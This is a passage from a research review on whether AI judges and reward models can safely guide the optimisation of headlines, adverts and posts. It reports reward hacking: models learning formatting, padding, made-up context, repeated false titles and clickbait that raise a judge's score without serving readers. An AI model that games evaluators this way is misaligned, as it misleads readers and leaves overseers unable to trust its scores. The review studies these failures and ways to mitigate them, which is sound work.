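so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times larger. An engagement judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 may have this problem. Training would learn nothing from the tied scores that Gemini often gave in Maiorano's test.

An error can even speed up training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows this with an example in which one output is worth 1, another is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth −1. If the writing model starts out much more likely to write the 0.8 output, correct scores make it concentrate on that output, and it may take a very long time to find the best one. It finds the best one sooner if the reward model wrongly scores the 0.8 output as −1. This error lowers pair accuracy, just as a high score for a terrible post does.

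Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on very improbable outputs hardly affect training. However, the maximum probability their guarantee allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time, so it gives little protection against rare exploits in long training runs.

To see how much these effects matter in practice, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They then compared the actual improvement with each reward model's ordinary accuracy and with versions of accuracy that ignore some harmless mistakes. The revised versions usually predicted improvement better, but no version had a rank correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the results of training.

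Best-of-n results don't reliably show whether a judge is a good target for reinforcement learning either. In an experiment in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly under best-of-n, but reinforcement learning against two of them soon lowered quality.

### Accuracy on whose text?

Knowing who wrote the test pairs makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, each on a different mix of pairs from the writing model they planned to optimise and from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers. They added a sixth reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers very similar scores.

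| Training pairs from the writing model | Accuracy on the writing model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfectly accurate model | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Among the five ordinary reward models, the one with no training pairs from the writing model did best on UltraFeedback and worst on the writing model's own answers. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have chosen it. Yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination of results worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. An engagement judge tested only on natural posts is in a similar position.

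After one pass through the training data, real improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores, −0.28 with accuracy on the writing model's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. With only six reward models, including an artificial one that combined perfect accuracy with slow learning, these figures don't mean that accuracy generally hurts. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, real quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, so they lost some of their advantage.

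Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on the writing model's own answers. The rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.64 on those answers and 0.75 on the original mixture of answers from many models. With reinforcement learning results, it was 0.65 on the model's own answers and 0.61 on the mixture. One likely reason these findings differ from Razin and colleagues' is that Wen and colleagues' ten reward models differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so a model that was worse on one kind of text was probably worse on the others too. Razin and colleagues' models had learned from different kinds of text. An asked judge and a grounded judge also differ in what they learned from, so the one that is more accurate on natural posts may not be more accurate on an agent's posts.

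*R-Align* (2026) suggests that test accuracy can also mislead because it doesn't measure whether a judge's reasons are sound. It studies judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy on three test sets correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the models trained using these judges. A score that also took the soundness of the reasons into account correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. A judge that picks the right answer for a poor reason passes an ordinary accuracy test, but an agent can later produce text that satisfies only the poor reason.

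*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to the use of a language model as an engagement judge, because it concerns tasks whose answers a program can't check. It trained writing models against fine-tuned judges with 1.7 billion parameters and graded them with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All the writing models eventually earned very high scores from their own judges. But the larger model's grades fell very low for those trained against judges that answered without reasoning. When the judges reasoned first, the grades still fell as training went on, though from a higher peak and by less.

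More accurate reward models can also produce better training results. *RoboReward* (2026) compares reward models for simulated robots, where the simulator shows whether the robot has succeeded. Robots performed clearly better after training with reward models that had smaller errors on held-out recordings.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that stayed reliable as the writing model changed. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers checked its estimates against an answer key it never saw. Over 25,600 answers from each training run, its probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a more conventional judge on the same base model. Its average score never exceeded the true share of correct answers, so there was no sign of reward hacking. A judge can therefore stay reliable when the text changes,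 but the researchers could establish this only because they knew which of the new answers were correct.

### What carries over to engagement judges

Many of these studies use another model as the ground truth. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier experiments did this, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run. Meta's study of a reward model for adverts is an exception, because it tested the resulting adverts on real users.

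Using a gold model in place of human judgement probably makes over-optimisation look milder than it would be with people. If the gold model and the reward model both overrate confident language, an agent that adds more of it will score higher on both, although human readers may not see an improvement. Gao and colleagues list such correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

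Their reward models, like Aouad and colleagues', also had the advantage of learning from answers by the same writing model that the researchers later optimised. Jung and An's grounded judge learned from headlines by Upworthy's editors, so an agent's drafts may be unfamiliar to it before any optimisation begins. We can therefore expect the rise and fall with engagement judges too, but we can't tell from the values of α and β when the fall would start. The findings on training data apply only to grounded judges.

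The high correlation for *RewardBench 2* may not fully carry over to engagement judges either. A reward model that knows mathematics well can recognise a correct solution in any style, but the only standard for a headline is how readers respond. A consistent distortion in those responses, such as the influence of a platform's ranking system, matters more than random noise because more records of the same kind would not remove it.

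The evidence still favours using the more accurate of two judges to choose among a few drafts, provided that the test used similar text and the same kind of engagement. It doesn't support choosing a judge for training by accuracy on natural posts alone. Accuracy was often a poor guide even for reward models whose makers could compute the true score of every new answer. Nobody can compute the true number of clicks for a post that no reader has seen.

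## What content do optimisers find that fools a judge?

Optimisers find three kinds of content that raise a judge's score without serving readers. Some features, such as tidy formatting or extra length, raise the score but make no difference to readers. Garbled or repetitive wording can also raise it, even though it puts readers off. Other content does draw clicks, but by misleading readers.

| Content | Judge's score | Real clicks | What readers get |
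|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as added headings or padding | Rises | Hardly change | Much the same post |
| Off-putting, such as garbled or repetitive wording | Rises | Fall | A worse post |
| Misleading, such as a false or inflated headline | Rises | Rise | Disappointment after the click |

An engagement judge predicts clicks, so it is wrong when it favours content that readers ignore or find off-putting. When misleading content gets the clicks the judge predicted, the prediction is correct, and the mistake is to treat clicks as the goal. Training the judge on more records of reader behaviour can correct wrong predictions, such as high scores for headings that readers ignore. The same training would make the judge recommend misleading headlines more reliably, because those headlines do get clicks.

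Neutral exploits do less damage than off-putting ones. In the earlier worked example, an off-putting exploit could leave the chosen post worse than an average natural post.

### Layout that raised marks

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, accidentally found a clear case of a neutral exploit. Su was using reinforcement learning to train four small language models, each with four mixes of rewards. One reward was for answering questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o marked each response correct or not by comparing it with the reference answer.

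Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. The other run trained a Qwen3-4B model on HotpotQA alone, and Su also tracked the model's marks on SimpleQA, a question set it never trained on. The share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct stayed near 5% for about 400 training steps, then climbed to about 95%.

The model had not learned more facts. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% of all its answers contained the reference answer, down from 8.0% before training. About 40 of the 47 answers marked correct (85%) did not contain the reference answer. (The post's opening summary gives the 6.7% as a share of answers marked correct, but its table shows it is a share of all answers.) Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% is so far below the peak in the training curves.

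The layout had changed. The model now wrote longer answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, and 55% of its HotpotQA answers included a section of made-up context, compared with at most 13% in any other run. To test whether layout alone could raise the marks, Su had GPT-4o and then a newer OpenAI model reformat the answers without changing their content. For models that had not already adopted the style, the share marked correct rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. Su doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference, so part of the rise could come from facts that the reformatting models added.

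GPT-4o's mistakes were also consistent. When Su had it mark the same answers five times, 95–97% got the same mark every time, so averaging repeated marks would not have exposed the fault. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two of the judges it tested. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts, yet they favoured one of the two answer positions, choosing it about 69% and 63% of the time respectively.

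Su then replaced GPT-4o's long marking instructions with a five-line prompt that asked only whether the two answers meant the same, and has not seen the exploit since in many more runs. That is encouraging, but the exploit was already rare. If it turns up in one run in 16, there is a 36% chance that another 16 runs would all be clean even if the new prompt made no difference.

GPT-4o made these mistakes even though it was given the correct answer. An engagement judge has no reference answer to compare a post with, so it depends more on how the post reads.

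### Length

Judges' preference for longer text varies with the texts being compared. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a clear verdict. Some of those wins may be deserved, because a longer summary can contain more. When the researchers kept every summary at about a tenth of its article's length, the average length gap between winner and loser fell from 13–14 words to about one, and the longer summary won 57%.

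When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries of nearly equal length, judges that had to pick a winner reversed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. An agent's later drafts of one post may be at least as similar as these summaries, so the judge's choice between them could also depend on the order. Letting judges declare a tie and having them assess each criterion before deciding cut disagreements between the two orders by 44–65%.

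Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, including several released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. These values are surprisingly small, because two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.02 by chance in a sample of MT-Bench's size (2,391 pairs). The calculation may therefore have cancelled out some of the bias.

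*Judging the Judges* (2026) instead tested judges on pairs in which one answer had extra text. The table compares the two studies' results for the judges that both covered. The studies measure length preference on different scales, but zero means no preference on both.

| Judge | Ordinary answers (Norman and colleagues) | Lengthened answers (*Judging the Judges*) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
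| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The five judges look equally unbiased on ordinary answers. On the lengthened ones, Llama and the two Gemini models clearly preferred the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter. Someone choosing a judge from the first column would have no reason to avoid Llama, although an agent could get higher scores from it by padding. The contrast is only suggestive, because the studies used different prompts as well as different texts. The studies also tested chat answers, whereas a headline judge should favour length to some degree, since longer headlines got more clicks in the Upworthy tests.

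### Text that resembles the judge's own

Many studies report that language models favour their own writing, but a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Who Judges Matters*. They had a judge from each of four families of open models compare answers by all four, and tested whether a family's answers did better with its own judge than with the other three. No judge rated text that it had written itself.

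Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of their own model family. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues took human verdicts on the answers into account. The more obvious method is to compare a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the others. That would have given 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. All four families date from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

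Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, a judge from the writer's family assigned each word or word fragment in an answer about twice the probability that a judge from another family did. When the researchers added this predictability to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that predictability causes the preference.

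*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on selections instead of generated text, which removes most of the writer's style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whoever had made them. Style therefore seems to affect self-preference when the judge can't see who wrote a text, which fits what *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found about the influence of a response's style.

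Not every judge favours its own outputs. Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b, which both wrote and judged summaries, did not rate its own more favourably than the other judges did. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) allows for models that systematically disfavour their own outputs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a judge may pick its own wrong answer to a hard question because it can't tell which answer is right. It therefore measures how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answers than wrong answers from an equally capable model.

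A general bonus for text from the agent's model family does not affect best-of-n selection, because every draft comes from the same agent and gets the bonus. The bonus matters when the judge compares an agent's post with a person's. A judge that scores predictable text higher could affect best-of-n selection too, since some drafts are more predictable than others. Selection would then favour the most generic draft, which readers might find dull.

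### Broken and repetitive wording

Headline-writing models trained to maximise a score were producing off-putting text before today's language models existed. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a scorer to tell news headlines that had attracted many comments from headlines that a summarising program had written. On 100 headlines that people had labelled as sensational or not, the scorer was right 65% of the time. They then used its score as the reward for training a headline-writing model. One generated headline, which scored 0.99996 out of 1, began with a normal phrase about wearable devices and ended in a run of unrelated words.

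The scorer had learned to separate popular headlines from machine summaries. Neither group was meant to contain nonsense, so the training did little to teach the scorer to penalise it. Xu and colleagues didn't measure clicks, but readers are very unlikely to have liked this headline.

To fix this, the researchers limited the scorer's influence. If an article's real headline was already sensational, the writer learned mostly by imitating it. Otherwise, it learned mostly from the score. On the full set of articles, the score still had about three quarters of the total weight, and a few unnatural phrases came back. The researchers then left out the articles with the least sensational headlines, and the method worked much better. People called 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational.

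Repetition is a more likely fault in a writer that starts out fluent. Kyle Corbitt of OpenPipe, a company that helps developers train agents, gave an example in his talk *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025). He trained a reward model to predict upvotes on Hacker News, a technology news forum, and used its score to train a title writer. The titles improved for about 1,000 steps. At around step 1,200 the score jumped because the title writer had begun to give every article the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

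Corbitt thought the title would probably get upvotes, and it might once, despite being false. If it appeared above every article, readers would soon learn to ignore it. But the reward model scored one title at a time, so it could not detect the repetition. A test on natural posts has the same limitation if it scores each post separately.

The reward model had presumably learned that news of mass layoffs gets upvotes, which holds when the layoffs are real. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) studies this kind of failure, called causal Goodhart, and reports that models fine-tuned on Upworthy and StackExchange outcomes can pick up spurious cues. Corbitt solved his problem by adding a second judge that checked whether the article supported everything in the title. As with Su's five-line prompt, the judge has a narrow question that it can answer from the text it is given.

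### Clicks won by misleading

Training a model directly on real clicks removes the engagement judge, but it doesn't stop the model from exaggerating. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) studies this problem, and *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) presents results from the Upworthy tests. The standard approach there, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model to make the winning headline of each pair more likely and the losing one less likely. It multiplied clickbait phrases by 10 to 25. The model also overused its five most-used words and almost stopped using rare ones.

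*From What Works to Why It Works*, a seminar abstract about the same project, reports that "shocking" appeared in 0.7% of headlines before standard fine-tuning and in 43.7% afterwards. A word that helps when it is rare may do nothing when it appears in almost half of all headlines, and most of the articles under those headlines can't be shocking. Such headlines may win clicks for a while by misleading people, then put them off as the word becomes tiresome.

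The project's remedy is to give the model reasons as well as results:

1. A reasoning model looks at small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes why the winners won. It might suggest that they left a question open, put a person at the centre or included a detail that mattered to the audience.
2. The researchers test each proposed reason by whether it improves the headlines that the model writes across the training data.
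3. A search picks the best combination of reasons, and the model sees these in its instructions while it trains on the pairs.

DPO already has a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point, and the reasons influence the direction. This helps, plausibly because a model that already has "leave a question open" in its instructions is less likely to learn that the word "shocking" explains a win.

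The guided version produced less clickbait and hyperbole than standard fine-tuning and kept a richer vocabulary, although the researchers had not targeted any of these directly. Human raters also preferred its headlines. The benefit was largest when training data was scarce. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure at once, and neither did using reasons supplied by human experts. But the second step still needs a measure of headline quality, so the method depends on that measure being sound.

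Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, explain why removing the offending words may not be enough. They argue that clickbait takes ordinary ways of interesting a reader too far. Their list pairs a fair and a misleading use of each technique, as in these examples:

| Technique | Fair use | Misleading use |
|---|---|---|
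| Holding something back | Gives the main fact and leaves detail for the article | Hides an essential fact to force a click |
| Emphasis | Matches the importance of the event | Overstates it |
| Emotion | Brings out a feeling that the facts justify | Stirs up fear or outrage that they don't |
| Question | Points to something uncertain | Implies something false |

A judge that sees only the headline often can't tell the two columns apart, because the difference depends on what the article contains. Whether "a huge fall in prices" is an exaggeration depends on how far prices fell. Click records don't settle it either, because they show only that someone clicked, not whether the article matched the headline.

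Aperstein and colleagues steer their headline generator with two models, one that rewards interest and one that penalises clickbait. GPT-4o-mini wrote the clickbait examples used to train both models, starting from real Reuters headlines. In one case, it was told to withhold details from a headline about the US debt limit but added the word "shocking" instead. The penalty model may therefore have learned the words GPT-4o-mini tends to use in clickbait, and may miss misleading headlines that are calmly worded.

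Accurate content can also do harm as it gains clicks. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, develop a training method for news that aims to raise engagement and keep to the outlet's editorial line without the extra polarisation that ordinary language models bring. They treat polarisation as a separate objective because an increase in engagement doesn't reveal it. Even a perfect engagement judge would therefore fail to detect polarisation.

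### Do stronger judges resist these tricks?

Better judges seem to avoid some of these errors, but newer judges aren't always less biased, and a judge that does well on one test can do badly on another. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not reward extra length in *Judging the Judges*, and Claude Opus 5.5 at least marked question headlines down where a small model marked them up. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for one position in Claude Opus 4.6 (50.4% of choices, where 50% is neutral), but GPT-5.4 had a stronger preference than the much older GPT-4o (58.3% against 54.5%). Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where most answers are objectively right or wrong.

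These measurements all use text that nobody had optimised against the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* provides a harder test. It trained writing models using larger judges as well as its 1.7-billion-parameter ones, and gpt-oss-120b again marked the results. It also measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

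| Judge used in training | Agreement on fixed answers | Marks from gpt-oss-120b during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria for each task | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
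| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. Agreement on fixed answers did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges whose agreement differed by only 0.1 had opposite results.

The answers behind the last two rows show that the stronger judges were fooled. The researchers inspected 100 answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained against the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the model used the same strategy to fool the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. Text built to fool a judge can score highly with very little content. The strategy also fooled gpt-oss-120b, which is why its marks kept rising, and it still worked after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against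 it.

It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a widely used test of chat models, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That put the Llama model ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far more capable writer. Two other writing models trained in the same way scored lower on this test, so not every optimiser will find an exploit this good.

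The best judges of late 2026 are much stronger than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and may well recognise this strategy. But the Llama model was far weaker than either judge it fooled, and it found the strategy in about 1,000 training steps against a judge with only 4 billion parameters.

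## What happened when optimised content reached real people?

In a transfer test, researchers show judge-optimised content to real people and compare the real gain with the gain the judge predicted. Few have run one. More often, a company optimises text, publishes it and reports the change in clicks, but not the change its judge would have predicted. In these experiments, people usually responded better to the optimised text, but the gains were modest and the optimisation pressure was mild.

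### Sales pitches written for a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* provides the clearest comparison of a predicted gain with a real one. El and Zou trained models to write the social-media posts described earlier, sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, and campaign statements for US congressional candidates.

GPT-4o-mini simulated all twenty audience members. Each had a short first-person biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For every pair of texts, GPT-4o-mini wrote that member's thoughts and then chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would "like".

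El and Zou trained two writer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning, described earlier, makes the model more likely to produce the texts that the majority chose. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the twenty characters' comments on both texts. Unlike a vote for one pitch over the other, the comments may show which parts of a pitch worked.

El and Zou had the trained and untrained versions of a model write about the same new items, and the simulated audience chose between them. If training had not improved the model, the trained version would win half the time. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% its win rate was after training with text feedback. For the right-hand column, they repeated the whole experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city or the country.

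| Task and writer | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Qwen | +0.5 | +7.8 |
| Sales pitches, Llama | +5.9 | +7.1 |
| Campaign statements, Qwen | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| Campaign statements, Llama | +4.9 | +7.1 |
| Social-media posts, Qwen | +7.5 | +5.7 |
| Social-media posts, Llama | +2.4 | +5.8 |

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a "7.5% engagement boost" for Qwen's posts. This means the simulated readers preferred the trained model's post in 57.5% of comparisons, not that the posts would get 7.5% more likes. Each simulated reader had to choose one of two posts, whereas a person scrolling through a feed can ignore both.

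The size of the gain also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved with the biographies but gained almost 8 points with the demographic profiles. El and Zou used each audience both to train the model and to score the result, so we can't tell whether the demographic profiles led Qwen to write better pitches or just made the scores easier to raise.

El and Zou tested one of these twelve results on people. They used the sales pitches that Llama wrote after training with text feedback on the biographies, and asked 38 people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the predicted gain over an even split, 5.9 points, was very close to the 6.2 points measured with people.

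This is good evidence that training did more than fit the text to GPT-4o-mini's preferences. El and Zou raise the possibility that a simulated audience favours text in its own style. If that fully explained the gain, people would have had no reason to share the preference.

The close match is partly luck, however. Even if all 925 answers were independent, the real gain could plausibly be between 3 and 9 points. But about 19 people judged each of the 49 products, and a pitch that appeals to one person is more likely to appeal to another, so the answers were not independent. If the correlation between two people's answers about the same product were only 0.1, the range would widen to about 1 to 12 points. The test is therefore stronger evidence that people preferred the trained text than that the simulation predicted the size of the gain.

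El and Zou also picked a condition in which the simulated gain was large. The same test on Qwen's pitches, where the predicted gain was 0.5 points, would have shown whether the simulated audience is also accurate when training hasn't helped.

The result is hard to extend to social media, because no person compared posts from the trained and untrained models. Sales pitches and posts have different purposes, and readers may object to an exaggeration in a post that shoppers would overlook in a pitch. The participants also didn't buy anything, so a pitch could win by inventing an attractive feature without anyone later returning the product. Trained models invented such features slightly more often than untrained ones.

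The optimisation pressure was also low, at most about that of best-of-2 selection, so a rare exploit had little chance to appear. A judge that predicts the gain at this level could still fail after many rounds of optimisation.

### Weak judges that raised real engagement

The largest live test used Meta's AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. Jiang and colleagues trained it against the click-rate reward model described earlier, which served as the judge. The reward model had learned from about 7 million pairs of human-written adverts, and Facebook had shown each advert at least 2,000 times. On new pairs, the reward model was surprisingly inaccurate, picking the advert with the higher click rate about 57% of the time.

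From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or an older model trained to imitate a set of good adverts. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for this relative increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be much smaller or about twice as large.

A judge this weak can help if most of its errors are random. In the earlier worked example, a pair accuracy of 57% corresponds to a correlation of 0.22 with real engagement, and selecting with such a judge still gives about a fifth of the gain that a perfect judge would. Noise in the clicks probably also made the reward model look worse than it was because, as in the Upworthy tests, some recorded winners weren't the better text.

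Advertisers also checked AdLlama's text before it reached anyone. The tool suggests variations of their own text, and they decide which to run, edit or ignore, so they could reject any that looked odd. Advertisers with AdLlama ran 18.5% more variations, although they created about the same number of adverts. Facebook favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more to choose from. The 6.7% is therefore the effect of the whole product, and we don't know how the same text would have done without the advertisers' checks.

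*Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. When Nextdoor emails users about a neighbour's post, the subject line is normally the first few words of the post. The test replaced these words with subject lines written by ChatGPT. In one comparison, ChatGPT's "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got 56% of the click rate of the post's own opening.

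Across the site, ChatGPT's subject lines reduced sessions (visits to Nextdoor) by 6.5%. The loss shrank to 2.8% when ChatGPT was prompted to extract an interesting part of the post instead of writing something new. Zeng and colleagues then added a judge, a small GPT-3 model fine-tuned on about 50,000 results from earlier tests comparing ChatGPT's lines with posts' opening words. The judge chose one of the two for each post. Sessions and advertising revenue each rose by 1% compared with always using the opening words.

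The judge was right on 66.9% of test pairs. A rule that always chose the post's own opening would have been right almost as often, since that opening had won about 60% of the training pairs. The judge chose ChatGPT's line in only 37% of the pairs where it was better, and 67% of the ChatGPT lines it chose were better than the post's own opening. If ChatGPT's line won as often in the test pairs as in the training pairs, the judge chose it for only about 22% of posts.

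So the judge helped largely by rejecting ChatGPT's lines. The lines it kept tended to replace openings that gave no information. For example, one post began "Good morning neighbors", and ChatGPT's line opened instead with the story of a boyfriend who had left and taken the only car.

Zeng and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as a judge without fine-tuning. When prompted to choose the more engaging line in each pair, it was right only 42.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They didn't use it to select subject lines on the live site, but it would probably have picked the less engaging line more often than not.

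### Learning from clicks without a separate judge

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's shopping platform trained a model to write product titles for adverts, using the results of live tests instead of a judge. The goal was to get more clicks than the existing titles written by sellers or the platform's staff.

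In their first attempt, Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write several titles for each product, tested the titles on shoppers and trained the model on 50,000 pairs in which a new title had beaten the existing one. The trained model's titles won only 42.1% of their live comparisons with the existing titles. They blame weak candidate titles and noisy click records. Most products had few views during the two-week test, so chance often decided which title won.

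The improved method works as follows:

1. For each of 200,000 products, the system finds five titles of similar products that have already done well or that experts wrote. A model imitates the style of each, which gives a million new titles.
2. The platform tests these titles against the existing ones for two weeks on 5% of its traffic. It runs the same test on a separate group of users to see which results repeat.
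3. Whenever a new title beats the existing one, the two form a training pair. A pair counts for more if the gain in clicks was large, and it counts half as much if the result did not repeat.
4. The writer trains on 500,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method described earlier.

Chen and colleagues then tested each version of the writer on a million products that were not in the training data.

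| How the writer learned | New title beat the existing one | Change in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitates one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the best new title for each product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Standard DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

Without click data, the model wrote worse titles than people, as ChatGPT did at Nextdoor, but it wrote better ones when it had that data. Training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because standard DPO reached 56.0% with better candidates and ten times as many pairs, up from 42.1% in the first attempt.

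After release to the platform's full traffic, the new titles raised the click rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. The two-week test had shown a gain four times as large, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Even a large test with real clicks can apparently overstate a lasting gain, and a judge that matched the test's results perfectly would have overstated the gain too.

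The paper describes only one round of this process. A writer that trained on fresh clicks every week would face a different risk from an agent that optimises against a fixed judge, because the records it learned from would change along with its titles. A title style that had stopped working would start losing tests.

### Where a higher score stopped helping

The live experiments show a few signs of over-optimisation, but none shows its full course. At Nextdoor, Zeng and colleagues increased the number of ChatGPT subject lines the judge could choose from. The judge's average score was 1.18 times as high with two lines as with one, 1.29 times with three and 1.42 times with five. But when they tried larger sets on real users, they saw no promising gain in engagement over a choice between two.

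The judge's higher scores were a poor guide to what users did. One possible reason is over-optimisation. Another is that the judge had already rejected the worst subject lines and couldn't reliably rank the rest. Zeng and colleagues suspect noise, because this experiment lacked a feature that let users share stored subject lines.

Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned a writer on the subject lines that had won earlier tests. The judge scored its lines at least as high as the post's opening words for 84% of posts, compared with 45% for ChatGPT. However, 72% of the fine-tuned writer's successful lines were identical to the opening words. It had mostly learned to copy the text it was supposed to improve, and each copy counted as a success in the preference rate. They noticed this before release and kept ChatGPT as the writer.

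Jiang and colleagues saw over-optimisation while training AdLlama. The reward model's score kept rising, but the adverts eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers used a separate reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human ratings to choose an earlier version of AdLlama. Facebook users never saw the later versions, so the 6.7% gain applies only to a version from before the adverts got worse.

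The closest example of a live failure is the Meta chat model mentioned earlier. Its engagement depth fell even though its win rate under Nie and colleagues' reward model was far higher than usual. The case involves conversations, not posts, but it shows that a judge's score can rise sharply while engagement among users falls, even at a company that checks its models in live tests.

### Where simulated readers differed from real ones

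Simulated readers seem better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Jung and An cite Feroz and Kunst's *Can AI debias the news?* (2026), which found that language models could make news more acceptable to readers across party lines, but that simulated readers overstated the effect of the rewritten headlines. The study measured how receptive people were to the news, not whether they clicked, and the rewriting aimed to reduce bias, not to raise a judge's score. Still, it directly compares real and simulated responses to rewritten headlines, and its result is less favourable to simulated readers than El and Zou's.

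Wider evidence is consistent with this. Jung and An cite a 2026 review by Graeber and Roth of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size. Two other attempts they cite used simulated users to predict the results of past A/B tests, and got the direction right in 70–80% of cases.

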